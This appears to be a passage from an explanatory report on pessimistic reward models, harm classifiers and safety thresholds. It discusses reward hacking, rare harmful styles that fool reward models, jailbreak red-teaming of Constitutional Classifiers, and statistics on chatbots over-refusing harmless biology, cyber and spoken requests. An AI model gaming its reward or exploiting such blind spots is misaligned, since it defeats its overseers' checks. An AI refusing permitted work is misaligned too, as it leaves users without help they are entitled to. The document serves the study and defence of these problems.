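The mean selects H, even though one model scores it zero. The other three rules are pessimistic and reject H. The lowest score and the lower confidence bound (the mean minus one standard deviation) both select F. The variance penalty selects G, because squaring makes small disagreements count for little and large ones for a lot.

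Taking the lowest score has no adjustable setting, but it becomes more pessimistic as the ensemble grows.

A developer can also calculate a lower bound from a single reward model. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response. They estimate the weights from n comparisons, allowing some annotators to be more reliable than others. The pessimistic reward is

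estimated reward − q × standard error,

where q sets the degree of caution. The standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and it is largest for combinations of features that are rare in the data. Liu and colleagues prove that this bound equals the lowest reward that any plausible set of weights would give the response, so for this kind of model a confidence bound and a worst case are the same thing.

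They also prove that choosing the response with the highest bound gives a reward close to the best candidate's, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The data only have to cover the features of the best responses well, because the bound discourages choosing responses whose features are poorly covered. But the guarantee requires a set of plausible weights that is likely to contain all the true weights at once. With 100 features and 95% confidence, q has to be about 11, compared with 1.96 for a single reward.

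### One formula for the three rules

Reward over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, is the tendency of a chatbot's reward to keep rising in training after its responses have stopped improving. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Coste and colleagues tried to remedy this by combining the scores of an ensemble of reward models, using the mean, the lowest score or a penalty for variance, and found that the pessimistic rules reduced over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues also found in 2023 that ensembles helped, but some failures remained because every member shared them.

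Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can replace the reward model's probability distribution for a response's reward with a worse one. The adversary pays a price of β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution is from the old one. The adversary does best by shifting probability toward low rewards, and the resulting worst case is

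effective reward = −β·log E[exp(−r/β)].

This is the linex formula in another form. If the harm Y of a response is its reward with the sign reversed, and a is 1/β, the effective reward is the negative of the linex estimate, (1/a)·log E[exp(aY)]. For a normally distributed reward with mean μ and variance σ², it simplifies to

μ − σ²/(2β),

which matches the linex correction of (a/2)σ². A developer can therefore reach the same pessimistic reward by imagining an adversary or by deciding that overstated rewards are exponentially bad.

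As β grows, the adversary can change less and the formula approaches the mean, while as β falls toward zero, the formula approaches the lowest score in the ensemble. The variance penalty is exact for normal distributions but can be very inaccurate for lopsided ones. For response H with β = 0.5, the exact formula gives 0.69, while the variance penalty gives −0.54, which is lower than any of the four scores.

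Hahami and colleagues recommend using the β of the drift penalty here too, so that developers don't have to tune a separate setting. This makes some sense, because a weak drift penalty allows a wider search, which finds more overestimated responses. But they acknowledge that the two settings do different jobs and need not be equal. They also warn that an ensemble of five estimates the variance poorly, with a typical relative error of about 71%. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show whether the formula works better than a tuned penalty.

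Uncertainty alone does not justify pessimism. Hahami and colleagues show that another standard derivation, which treats choosing a response as a problem of Bayesian inference, gives the same formula with the signs changed, so that uncertainty raises the effective reward. And a developer who wants the highest expected reward, less the drift penalty, should use the mean. The case for pessimism is that the stated uncertainty may be wrong, and that training will push the model toward the responses for which it is most wrong.

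### Training a reward model to be pessimistic

The ensemble rules require a measure of uncertainty. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, avoid this by letting a search find the overestimated responses. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and repeats these steps:

1. For each prompt, the chatbot writes 64 responses, and the current reward model picks the best.
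2. Training lowers the score of that response relative to the score of a response from the reference model.
3. Training also penalises the reward model for predicting the annotators' recorded preferences badly.

Lowering a high score that the preference data support makes the reward model's predictions worse, so the score stays high. When the data contain little evidence about a response, its score can fall with almost no effect on the predictions. Training must compare the score with that of a reference response, because otherwise it could lower every score by the same amount, which would change no choices.

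Xu and colleagues tested PET on text summarisation with billion-parameter language models. A larger model judged how often the resulting summaries were better than ones written by people. After PET, the researchers trained the chatbot with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with and without the drift penalty.

| Reward model | Win rate with drift penalty | Win rate without drift penalty |
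|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic (PET) | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Training on the ordinary reward model without the penalty failed badly, and PET prevented this failure. The chatbot trained on the pessimistic reward moved about 12 times as far from the reference model, measured by KL divergence, as the one trained on the ordinary reward with the penalty. So a chatbot can move far from the reference model without its summaries getting worse.

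However, PET's best result was only 0.6 percentage points above the ordinary method's. PET mostly replaced one form of caution with another, and using both gave a worse result than using either alone.

PET's advantage was clearer on a second task, continuing film reviews with positive sentiment. The same model supplied the preference labels and measured success. PET scored 98.3%, compared with 91.8% for ordinary PPO with the penalty and 95.0% for the best of the other methods.

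With best-of-n sampling, PET won 38.2% of comparisons at n = 16 and 36.8% at n = 128, while the ordinary reward model's win rate rose from 28.4% to 34.2%. The ordinary model was still benefiting from a larger search, so PET's advantage here can't come only from preventing over-optimisation. None of the experiments involved harmful content.

A different kind of search might also find errors that PET's search missed. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) gives a variant of best-of-n sampling that provably eliminates reward hacking but, according to the paper, may be too conservative in practice.

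### Pessimism without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a chatbot on the annotators' comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Relative to the reference model, it raises the probability of each preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The chatbot's implicit reward for a response is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training raised the response's probability, up to a constant for each prompt. This implicit reward can also be over-optimised.

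*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) adds pessimism with an ensemble. Its method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains one version of the chatbot on each. It then adjusts the versions' probabilities to a common scale and gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest adjusted value.

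Ignoring that adjustment, suppose two versions give three possible responses these probabilities:

| Response | Version 1 | Version 2 | Lowest | PEPO | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| Second | 30% | 40% | 30% | 60% | 35% |
| Third | 10% | 50% | 10% | 20% | 30% |

PEPO favours the second response, the only one to which both versions give a fairly high probability. To sample from this distribution, the system can draw a response from one version, then accept it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any version gives that response, divided by the probability from the version that produced it. In this example, it accepts half of its drafts. It needs more attempts when the versions disagree more, and Barla and colleagues suggest that it could answer "I do not know" after too many failed attempts, which would turn disagreement about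 an unfamiliar prompt into a refusal. Their large experiments use a faster approximation that combines the versions one word fragment at a time.

In tests on chatbots with 7 to 34 billion parameters, ordinary DPO improved for the first few passes through the data and then got markedly worse. With a large enough ensemble, PEPO improved and then levelled off. Barla and colleagues also compared PEPO with two other methods designed to prevent over-optimisation. A Llama chatbot trained with PEPO beat its original version on 76.1% of prompts, compared with 70.7% and 69.7% for the other methods. For a Mistral chatbot, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%.

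Two or three versions were enough, and for two of the chatbots, adding more reduced performance because each version learned from less data. The theoretical guarantee requires 49 versions, even with only 1,000 possible prompts, ten possible responses to each and 90% confidence. It also assumes a finite set of prompts and responses, small enough for the same ones to recur in the data. The experiments are good evidence that PEPO works, but the theorem doesn't explain why such small ensembles are enough.

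Pessimism about reward is different from keeping the chatbot close to a reference model. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot with DPO at three strengths of the drift penalty, then trained each version further on an ensemble of reward models. They measured damage by adding up how far growth in the learned reward outpaced growth in accuracy at school mathematics. The total rose from 31 to 43 to 146 as the strength of the original penalty increased.

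This is weak evidence that early caution makes later over-optimisation worse. Three results would fall in that order by chance one time in six, and the measure was erratic, once falling to about minus three million for the least conservative chatbot. The experiment also didn't test a pessimistic reward model. But it is a reminder that a cautious starting point doesn't protect a chatbot from errors in the reward it is later trained on.

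### When every model makes the same mistake

All the ensemble rules treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty, and reward models often disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models trained on the same comparisons that shared a frozen language model and differed only in a small final component. The variance of their scores for the same response ranged from 3 to 14. Some of this variance may be harmless, because two models whose scores differ by a constant still rank responses identically.

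The main objection to ensembles is that they don't catch errors that all the models share. Suppose a fourth response, J, is worthless but contains a trick that every reward model in the earlier example overrates, so all four score it at 3.0. Its mean, lowest score and confidence bound are all 3.0, and every rule selects it. Models trained on the same comparisons, or built from the same language model, can easily share such errors.

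Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, make the objection precise. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part c and an individual part u, all independent and averaging zero. For an ensemble of J models,

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J, and

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J,

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. The shared error doesn't appear in the second formula at all. Disagreement can be low when the ensemble is badly wrong, and high when the individual errors largely cancel.

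No statistic computed from the scores can detect an error that all the models share. If every model overrates a response by 2, the scores are the same as if the response really were better by 2. Afrin and Shihab therefore conclude that detecting shared errors requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

They also calculate how many independent models an ensemble is worth. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, the effective number is

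J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ).

In their tests, four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. Four independent models would halve the standard deviation of the average error, but these four reduce it by only about 18%.

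Afrin and Shihab then combined the scores of five reward models in different ways to pick the best of 32 answers to each school mathematics problem. On 120 test problems, using the mean score gave 12 correct picks, while using the lowest score or an uncertainty penalty gave 13 each. Using the best single model gave 9. So using an ensemble seemed to help, but pessimism added nothing measurable. The test couldn't have revealed a modest benefit, though, because it was small and only 3% of the chatbot's answers were correct.

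If a developer checks the ensemble against one trusted outside judge, that judge's random errors look exactly like errors shared by all the models. With two judges whose errors are independent, the developer can measure the ensemble's error against each and take the covariance of the two measurements, which removes the judges' own noise. But good judges are hard to find. The scores of two outside models had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank responses in opposite orders. Judging harm is usually closer to the open-ended case, because there is no answer key.

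PEPO's separate training data reduce errors specific to one sample of comparisons, but they don't remove errors that come from the shared starting model or from annotators who all overlook the same kind of harm.

### Low average error and high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a paper at the 2025 machine learning conference ICML, shows that training one reward model until its average error is tiny may not prevent these problems. The paper measures regret, the reward a system loses by not acting in the best way, on a scale where 0 is the best possible behaviour and 1 the worst. An error-regret mismatch occurs when a reward model has low average error on its data but the system that maximises it has high regret.

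The paper proves that a low enough average error in the reward model guarantees low regret if the data include every possible act. But how low the error must be depends on how rare the rarest act is. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the rarest act makes up one millionth of the data. If the system chooses an act that is worse than the best one by 0.1, the reward model's errors on those two acts must add up to at least 0.1. The average error is then at least 0.1 × 0.000001, or one ten-millionth. Only an average error below that rules out a regret of 0.1, and no developer could measure an error that small.

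In a summary of the paper for the forum LessWrong, co-author Lukas gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. Harmful answers can come in many styles, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space. Such answers are so rare in the data that a reward model can score them highly with almost no effect on its average error. Training the chatbot with that reward model may then teach it to give them.

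Collecting different data doesn't always help. If there are 100 distinct styles of harmful answer, at least one must make up 1% or less of any dataset. If the developer accepts an average error of 1%, the reward model could be completely wrong about that style.

The drift penalty doesn't reliably prevent this either. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer a probability of one in a million, and β is 0.1. Under the formula for the ideal result of RLHF, that answer becomes more likely than all the others combined once its reward exceeds theirs by about 1.4.

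These worst-case results show that a bad reward model could pass the test, not that ordinary training is likely to produce one. Lukas calls them "weak evidence" that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use, and notes that deep learning often does better than the worst case.

The guarantees for pessimistic methods avoid the dependence on the rarest act by promising less. Xu and colleagues prove that best-of-n sampling with PET's reward does about as well as best-of-n sampling with any other reward model, as long as the data cover the responses that the other one would select. Barla and colleagues prove a similar result for PEPO. The amount of data they need grows with a coverage coefficient, which for a single prompt is the sum over responses of

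(probability under the good policy)² / (probability in the data).

If a good policy always gives one particular response, the coefficient is 10 when that response makes up 10% of the data and 1,000 when it makes up 0.1%. It doesn't matter if bad responses are rare in the data, because pessimism steers the system away from them. But if good responses are also missing, the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

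PET's theorem also assumes that the true reward is among those the reward model can represent. The Bayesian harm bound has a similar condition. If no reward model of the chosen kind can represent a particular harm, the worst case over all of them won't include it.

### Permitting little beyond the known good cases

A yes-or-no harm boundary has the same difficulty with unfamiliar cases, because many boundaries fit the examples equally well but classify other cases differently. In *Conservative concept boundary*, an entry on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, Yudkowsky proposes choosing a boundary that is simple and permits as little as possible.

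He illustrates this with numbers. A person says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are examples of a concept, and that 4, 14 and 28 are not. All four rules below fit these answers.

| Rule | How many numbers it permits | 7 | 9 | 9⁹⁹⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers | Infinitely many | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 | Yes | No | No |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | No | No | No |

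An ordinary learner that prefers simple rules might choose the first, which permits numbers that look nothing like the examples. The last rule is safe but useless, because it permits nothing new. Yudkowsky wants something like the second or third. The entry doesn't specify how much extra complexity to accept in order to exclude 9 and 15.

A commenter on the entry suggested that this is just a classifier with a heavy penalty for wrongly permitting something. But the penalty makes no difference if the developer counts errors only on the examples, because none of the four rules makes errors there. It matters once the developer considers how likely each rule is to be right.

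Suppose the four rules have probabilities of 50%, 25%, 20% and 5%, in the order of the table. Then 7 has a 5% chance of being forbidden, 9 has a 25% chance, and 9⁹⁹⁹ has a 50% chance. A system with the 10% threshold permits only the primes from 3 to 19. If a miss is only twice as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 33%, and the system permits the odd numbers from 3 to 19. An unbiased estimate and a cautious decision can therefore produce a conservative concept, if the system considers enough rules and gives them sensible probabilities. A learner that keeps only the most likely rule lacks the information to do this, because it has discarded the other rules and their probabilities.

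### Burritos, poisons and judges

Yudkowsky's other example is an AI system that has to make a burrito safe to eat. A developer could show it examples of poisoned burritos, but a system that has learned to avoid botulinum toxin may still use ricin, and one that has learned to avoid both may still use radioactive iodine. With a conservative concept, the developer instead shows the system a few good burritos and relies on it to stay close to them. The developer doesn't have to think of every poison, as long as the good examples contain none.

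The concept has to apply to the burrito itself, not a picture of it, because a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one. Yudkowsky would also apply the concept to plans. The system should buy ingredients and cook them rather than build a burrito with nanomachines, and it could flag any unusual step for a person to check. But he warns that a strong enough search might find something dangerous even inside a narrow boundary.

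Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, doubted that conservative concepts need special work. In a comment on the proposal, Christiano (2016) felt "hopeless" about cases where nobody can check a burrito and the developer simply hopes that the system will extend the concept as intended. But he argued that if a judge can determine whether a burrito is good, given enough time, a system trained on the judge's verdicts gets more reward for making things that are definitely burritos than for taking risks. The system will then learn a cautious concept anyway, if one is easy to learn.

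Yudkowsky asked in reply whether this assumes a judge that the system can't tamper with and that recognises poisons its builders didn't know about. He thought extending a concept cautiously from samples was much simpler than defining an ideal test. Christiano answered that the judge might need to be only modestly more powerful than the system. If the judge checks only 1% of burritos, it can use 50 times the resources on each that the system used to make it, and checking still takes only half the resources of production. He thought this was probably enough, and called finding a way for the judge to win the biggest open problem for his approach.

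Random checks work well in training, when nobody eats the burritos, but they are weaker after release. If the system starts using a new poison and the judge checks 1% of burritos, an average of 99 poisoned ones get through before the judge checks one. Christiano's argument is therefore strongest for harms that a judge can recognise and that show up during training. Conservative concepts are more useful when the system may encounter something after release that no judge has seen.

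### Listing what is allowed or what is forbidden

In practice, choosing between an unbiased and a conservative estimate often means deciding what to do with cases that resemble none of the examples. A system that lists what is forbidden lets them through, while one that lists what is allowed blocks them.

Suppose 50 of every 1,000 requests to a chatbot are unfamiliar, and 5 of those 50 are harmful. Listing what is forbidden lets all 50 through and produces 5 misses, while listing what is allowed blocks all 50 and produces 45 false alarms. Blocking is better if a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. This is the 10% rule applied to unfamiliar requests as a group, because the system can't separate the harmful ones from the harmless ones.

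Whether to block unfamiliar requests depends on who is sending them. If attackers learn that the system lets unfamiliar styles through, they will use those styles, as with the cat emojis. Once half of the unfamiliar requests are harmful, blocking them is better if a miss is even slightly worse than a false alarm.

How well pessimism works also depends on how varied the good cases are. A developer can list the accounts to which an AI agent may send money, and the list will cover nearly every legitimate payment. But nobody can list all the harmless questions people ask a chatbot, so the system would have to use a learned model to judge how similar a new question is to known harmless ones, and that model can also be wrong about unfamiliar questions.

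## Harm classifiers, false alarms and the loss of usefulness

Nearly all requests to a chatbot are harmless, so even a classifier that is rarely wrong about harmless requests can block many more of them than harmful ones. Suppose a chatbot receives ten million requests, 100 of them harmful, and its harm classifier catches 95 of the harmful ones. The table compares two false-alarm rates.

| False-alarm rate | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked per harmful one stopped | Implied badness of a miss, relative to a false alarm |
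|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 38,000 | 400 | 11,000 |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 53 | 1,700 |

The last column shows what each threshold implies about the developer's priorities. A developer who prefers the classifier with the 0.05% rate to no classifier must think a miss is at least 53 times as bad as a false alarm. But 53 is an average over everything the classifier blocks, and the developer could instead raise the threshold slightly to let through only the least suspicious of those requests. If scores are normally distributed, with the same spread for harmful and harmless requests, a request exactly at the threshold has only about a 0.06% chance of being harmful. By the usual threshold formula, blocking it makes sense only if a miss is at least 1,700 times as bad as a false alarm.

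A developer can cut false alarms by raising the threshold or by building a more accurate classifier. The classifier with the 0.38% false alarm rate scores the average harmful request 4.3 standard deviations above the average harmless one. Raising its threshold until the rate falls to 0.05% would mean catching 85 of every 100 harmful requests instead of 95. To reach that rate and still catch 95, a more accurate classifier would have to separate the two averages by 4.9 standard deviations.

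### Two generations of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published figures for both kinds of error. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting the chatbot to answer all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power.

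The researchers then tested an improved version on 10,000 computer-generated attacks. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. In a public demonstration with 339 participants, one team found a universal jailbreak.

In the 5,000 conversations Anthropic tested, the rise in refusals amounted to about 19 extra refusals, which was not statistically significant. The rise could still matter, because the same rate would mean 38,000 extra refusals in ten million requests.

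Cunningham and colleagues compared several designs for the next generation of classifiers. The earlier system used separate classifiers for the request and the response. An "exchange" classifier reads both together, so it can recognise a harmful response that looks harmless on its own.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the previous generation | Serious vulnerabilities found per 1,000 attack attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
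|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 28% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier roughly halved both kinds of error by using more information, which no change of threshold could have done. It also used 50% more computing. The cascade then cut computing by about four fifths without making either error worse. The final system uses about one fortieth of the computing that the exchange classifier does. But it refused slightly more traffic than the cascade, while attackers found fewer vulnerabilities in it, so the last step looks more like a trade between the two errors than an improvement in both.

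The vulnerability figure for the final system is also very uncertain because it comes from a single discovery in about 198,000 attempts. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.028 per 1,000, which is above the previous generation's measured rate.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's rate, which was estimated at 0.38% from 5,000 conversations. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is only about a third. The new system is better by either comparison, but most of the reported improvement in refusals may come from the imprecision of the older estimate.

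### Cascades and cheap false alarms

The final system starts with a probe, a very simple model that reads the chatbot's internal activations (the numbers it computes while generating text). The chatbot computes these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. If the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier examines the exchange, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to refuse.

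In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a second check. Ten million requests would therefore lead to 550,000 second checks but only 5,000 refusals. If the probe refused requests itself at the same threshold, the chatbot would refuse about 110 times as many.

The probe needs to be this cautious because nothing later in the system can correct its misses. If it sends 90% of harmful requests to the larger classifier, the system can't catch more than 90%, however good that classifier is. A false alarm from the probe only uses some extra computing. If wrongly refusing a request is 1,000 times as bad as running an unnecessary check, the probability threshold for sending a request to the larger classifier should be roughly a thousandth of the threshold for refusing it.

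This makes the cascade a good place for caution, which the developer can apply by setting a cautious threshold for the probe without biasing its score. The same score also counts toward the final decision, so if training had inflated it for some topics more than others, the inflation would carry over into refusals, where false alarms do more harm. An unbiased score lets the developer be cautious when setting the probe's threshold and less cautious when deciding what to refuse.

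The system also raises false alarms because it checks a response repeatedly while the chatbot writes it, and one high score is enough to stop the response. This is the optimiser's curse in reverse, because the highest of hundreds of scores tends to be an overestimate. Cunningham and colleagues reduce the problem by averaging scores over about 16 consecutive word fragments, so that an isolated spike doesn't end the response.

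Google researchers describe a cascade with two thresholds in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). The probe alone classifies inputs that score above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and a language model classifies the rest. Moving the thresholds further apart takes more computing but leaves fewer decisions to the probe. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also uses a probe followed by a larger model.

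### Fixing the miss rate first

Many developers would struggle to say whether a miss is 50 or 5,000 times as bad as a false alarm. In Neyman-Pearson classification, the developer instead sets the highest acceptable miss rate, then looks for the classifier that produces the fewest false alarms within that limit.

An obvious approach is to test the classifier on known harmful examples and pick the threshold that misses exactly 5% of them. But the examples are a random sample, so the true miss rate will be above 5% about half the time. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) demonstrates this failure in simulations and proposes a remedy called the umbrella algorithm, which works with any classifier that produces a score:

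1. Train the classifier, keeping n harmful examples aside.
2. Score those examples and sort them.
3. Choose the highest threshold that misses no more than m of them.

The number m has to be small enough that a classifier with a true miss rate of α would rarely do so well by luck. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, give the condition in a form equivalent to

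Σ C(n, j)·αʲ·(1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ ≤ δ, with j running from 0 to m,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples out of n, and δ is the acceptable chance that the true miss rate exceeds α.

With 1,000 held-out examples, a 5% limit and 95% confidence, m is 38, so the threshold can miss at most 3.8% of the sample instead of 5%. This margin grows with fewer examples. If the threshold misses none of the examples, the condition becomes (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, which requires 59 examples for a 5% limit, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. *Beyond Red-Teaming* proposes a "pessimistic" rule that sets the threshold at the lowest-scoring harmful example, which is justified when there are only just enough examples to meet this condition.

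*Imbalanced classification* (2020) contrasts this with choosing a threshold from the error penalties, which requires knowing the penalties and gives no guarantee about the miss rate. The Neyman-Pearson threshold also doesn't depend on how common harmful requests are. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) illustrates this with two overlapping groups whose averages are two standard deviations apart. If one group is treated as harmful and the other as harmless, and harmless cases are twice as common, a classifier that minimises total errors misses 25.7% of the harmful cases. The Neyman-Pearson threshold misses 5% whatever the ratio. If harmless requests were 100,000 times as common, as in the example with ten million requests, the classifier that minimises total errors would miss virtually all the harmful ones.

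However, the method doesn't limit false alarms. With these two groups, keeping misses to 5% means blocking about 36% of harmless requests. A developer who wants to block fewer has to allow more misses or build a better classifier.

*Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that mislabelled examples can also make the method too conservative. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 held-out "harmful" examples are actually harmless and score very low. They account for 30 of the 38 permitted misses, leaving only 8 for the 970 truly harmful examples, or 0.8%. This makes the threshold much lower than the developer intended, so the system blocks more harmless requests. If 50 examples are mislabelled, the threshold has to fall into the range of ordinary harmless requests. The paper's correction chooses a less strict threshold, and *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise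 via empirical likelihood* (2026) extends the idea to more than two categories.

Conformal risk control is a related method with a weaker guarantee and a simpler formula. To limit misses, the developer chooses the highest threshold for which

(m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 1,000 examples and a 5% limit, the threshold can miss 49 of them, compared with 38 under the umbrella algorithm. The method guarantees a miss rate of at most 5% on average over all the samples the developer might have drawn, so the true rate for the sample actually drawn could well be 6%. It needs only 19 examples for a 5% limit. It also works for graded losses, such as 1 for a catastrophic miss and 0.1 for a minor one, provided the losses have a maximum and never rise as the threshold becomes stricter.

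Neither method requires calibrated probabilities, since both use only the order of the scores. This is a considerable advantage because Liu and colleagues found that most of the harm classifiers they studied were overconfident. Calibration is also hard to check at the low probabilities where it matters most. Among 10,000 requests that each have a 0.06% chance of being harmful, only about six are harmful, so a developer would have to label a large number of requests to find out whether the true rate is 0.6% when the classifier gives 0.06%.

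Both methods require that future harmful requests resemble the held-out ones. A guarantee of 5% on last month's attacks gives little assurance about attacks that somebody designs next month to get past the threshold.

### Over-refusal in tests and in use

Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Text chatbots now do well on the older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on thousands of harmless prompts from these tests and found the classic benchmarks "close to saturated", meaning that the models rarely refused.

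Models wrongly refuse more often when the input is of a less familiar kind, such as speech. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models on spoken questions and found that Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of the harmless ones and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. Refusals fell when the researchers also described the background of the question in text, which suggests that the models make too little use of context.

*BioFirewall* (2026) asked language models to screen biological sequences for danger. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 57 of 100 stand-ins for toxins and 37 of 100 harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 of the stand-ins and 18 of the harmless sequences, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of either. Opus was better than Sonnet at telling the two groups apart, but every refusal is a failure for a screening tool because it leaves the sequence without a verdict.

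Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, includes tests on harmful and harmless requests in seven languages. The company tested each model on its own through the programming interface (API) and on its website, claude.ai, where the model also receives a page of standing instructions.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, API | Harmful requests handled safely, claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai |
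|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

For every model, the website's instructions reduced harmful responses and increased refusals, much as a lower threshold would. But models also differ in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. On the website, Fable 5.1 handled more harmful requests safely than Sonnet 5 while refusing about a fifth as many harmless ones. Newer models don't always improve on both measures. Anthropic found that on cybersecurity tasks for its coding agent, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more.

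The percentages for harmful requests probably exaggerate the danger. Anthropic graded these responses conservatively to reveal more kinds of failure, and many of those it marked as harmful discouraged drug use but contained some procedural detail. Conservative grading is sensible for finding problems, but it would be a poor basis for choosing between two models because it penalises the one that gives more detailed safety advice.

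These tests also left out the separate classifiers that Anthropic runs alongside its released models. A product that uses a model which refuses none of the harmless requests in the table can therefore still often fail to answer harmless questions.

### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

The clearest example is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. If they flag a request, a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at release) answers instead. Anthropic had tuned them cautiously and said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, while the earlier Constitutional Classifiers had refused 0.05% of requests. Sessions and requests aren't directly comparable, and some flagged sessions will have been dangerous, but the new classifiers clearly intervened far more often.

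The average also hides large differences between users. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw the weaker model take over on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another testing firm, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, as saying that Fable "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related". Another researcher found that even asking for secure code set off the classifiers.

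Many of these false alarms were intentional. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin", and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A later Anthropic post sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. The margin mainly affects the "low-risk dual use" category, where the company expects to allow many requests but still blocks a large fraction of them.

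Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for almost three weeks. Anthropic then widened its safety margin with a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. Its own tests had found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so accepting more false alarms may have prevented little harm. The trade-off makes more sense if Anthropic's own losses are counted, since one reported miss had just led to every user losing access to the model.

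Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Over several weeks, it rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier on new data. In its tests, the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no miss rate from before or after the change. The drop could therefore come from better accuracy, from accepting slightly more risk, or from both.

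Fable 5.1 continued this pattern in cybersecurity. It blocks significantly fewer defensive coding requests than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Anthropic says it intends to keep this wider margin while it works on the classifiers' accuracy, so a wide margin can temporarily substitute for accuracy. Anthropic argues that waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology.

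### Partial answers instead of refusals

A harm boundary usually forces a choice between answering and refusing, but a chatbot can also give a less detailed answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. OpenAI's earlier models tried to judge the user's intent, so wording easily swayed them. One of them, o3, gave a full technical answer to a question about setting off fireworks material from a distance, but refused a more suspicious wording of the same request.

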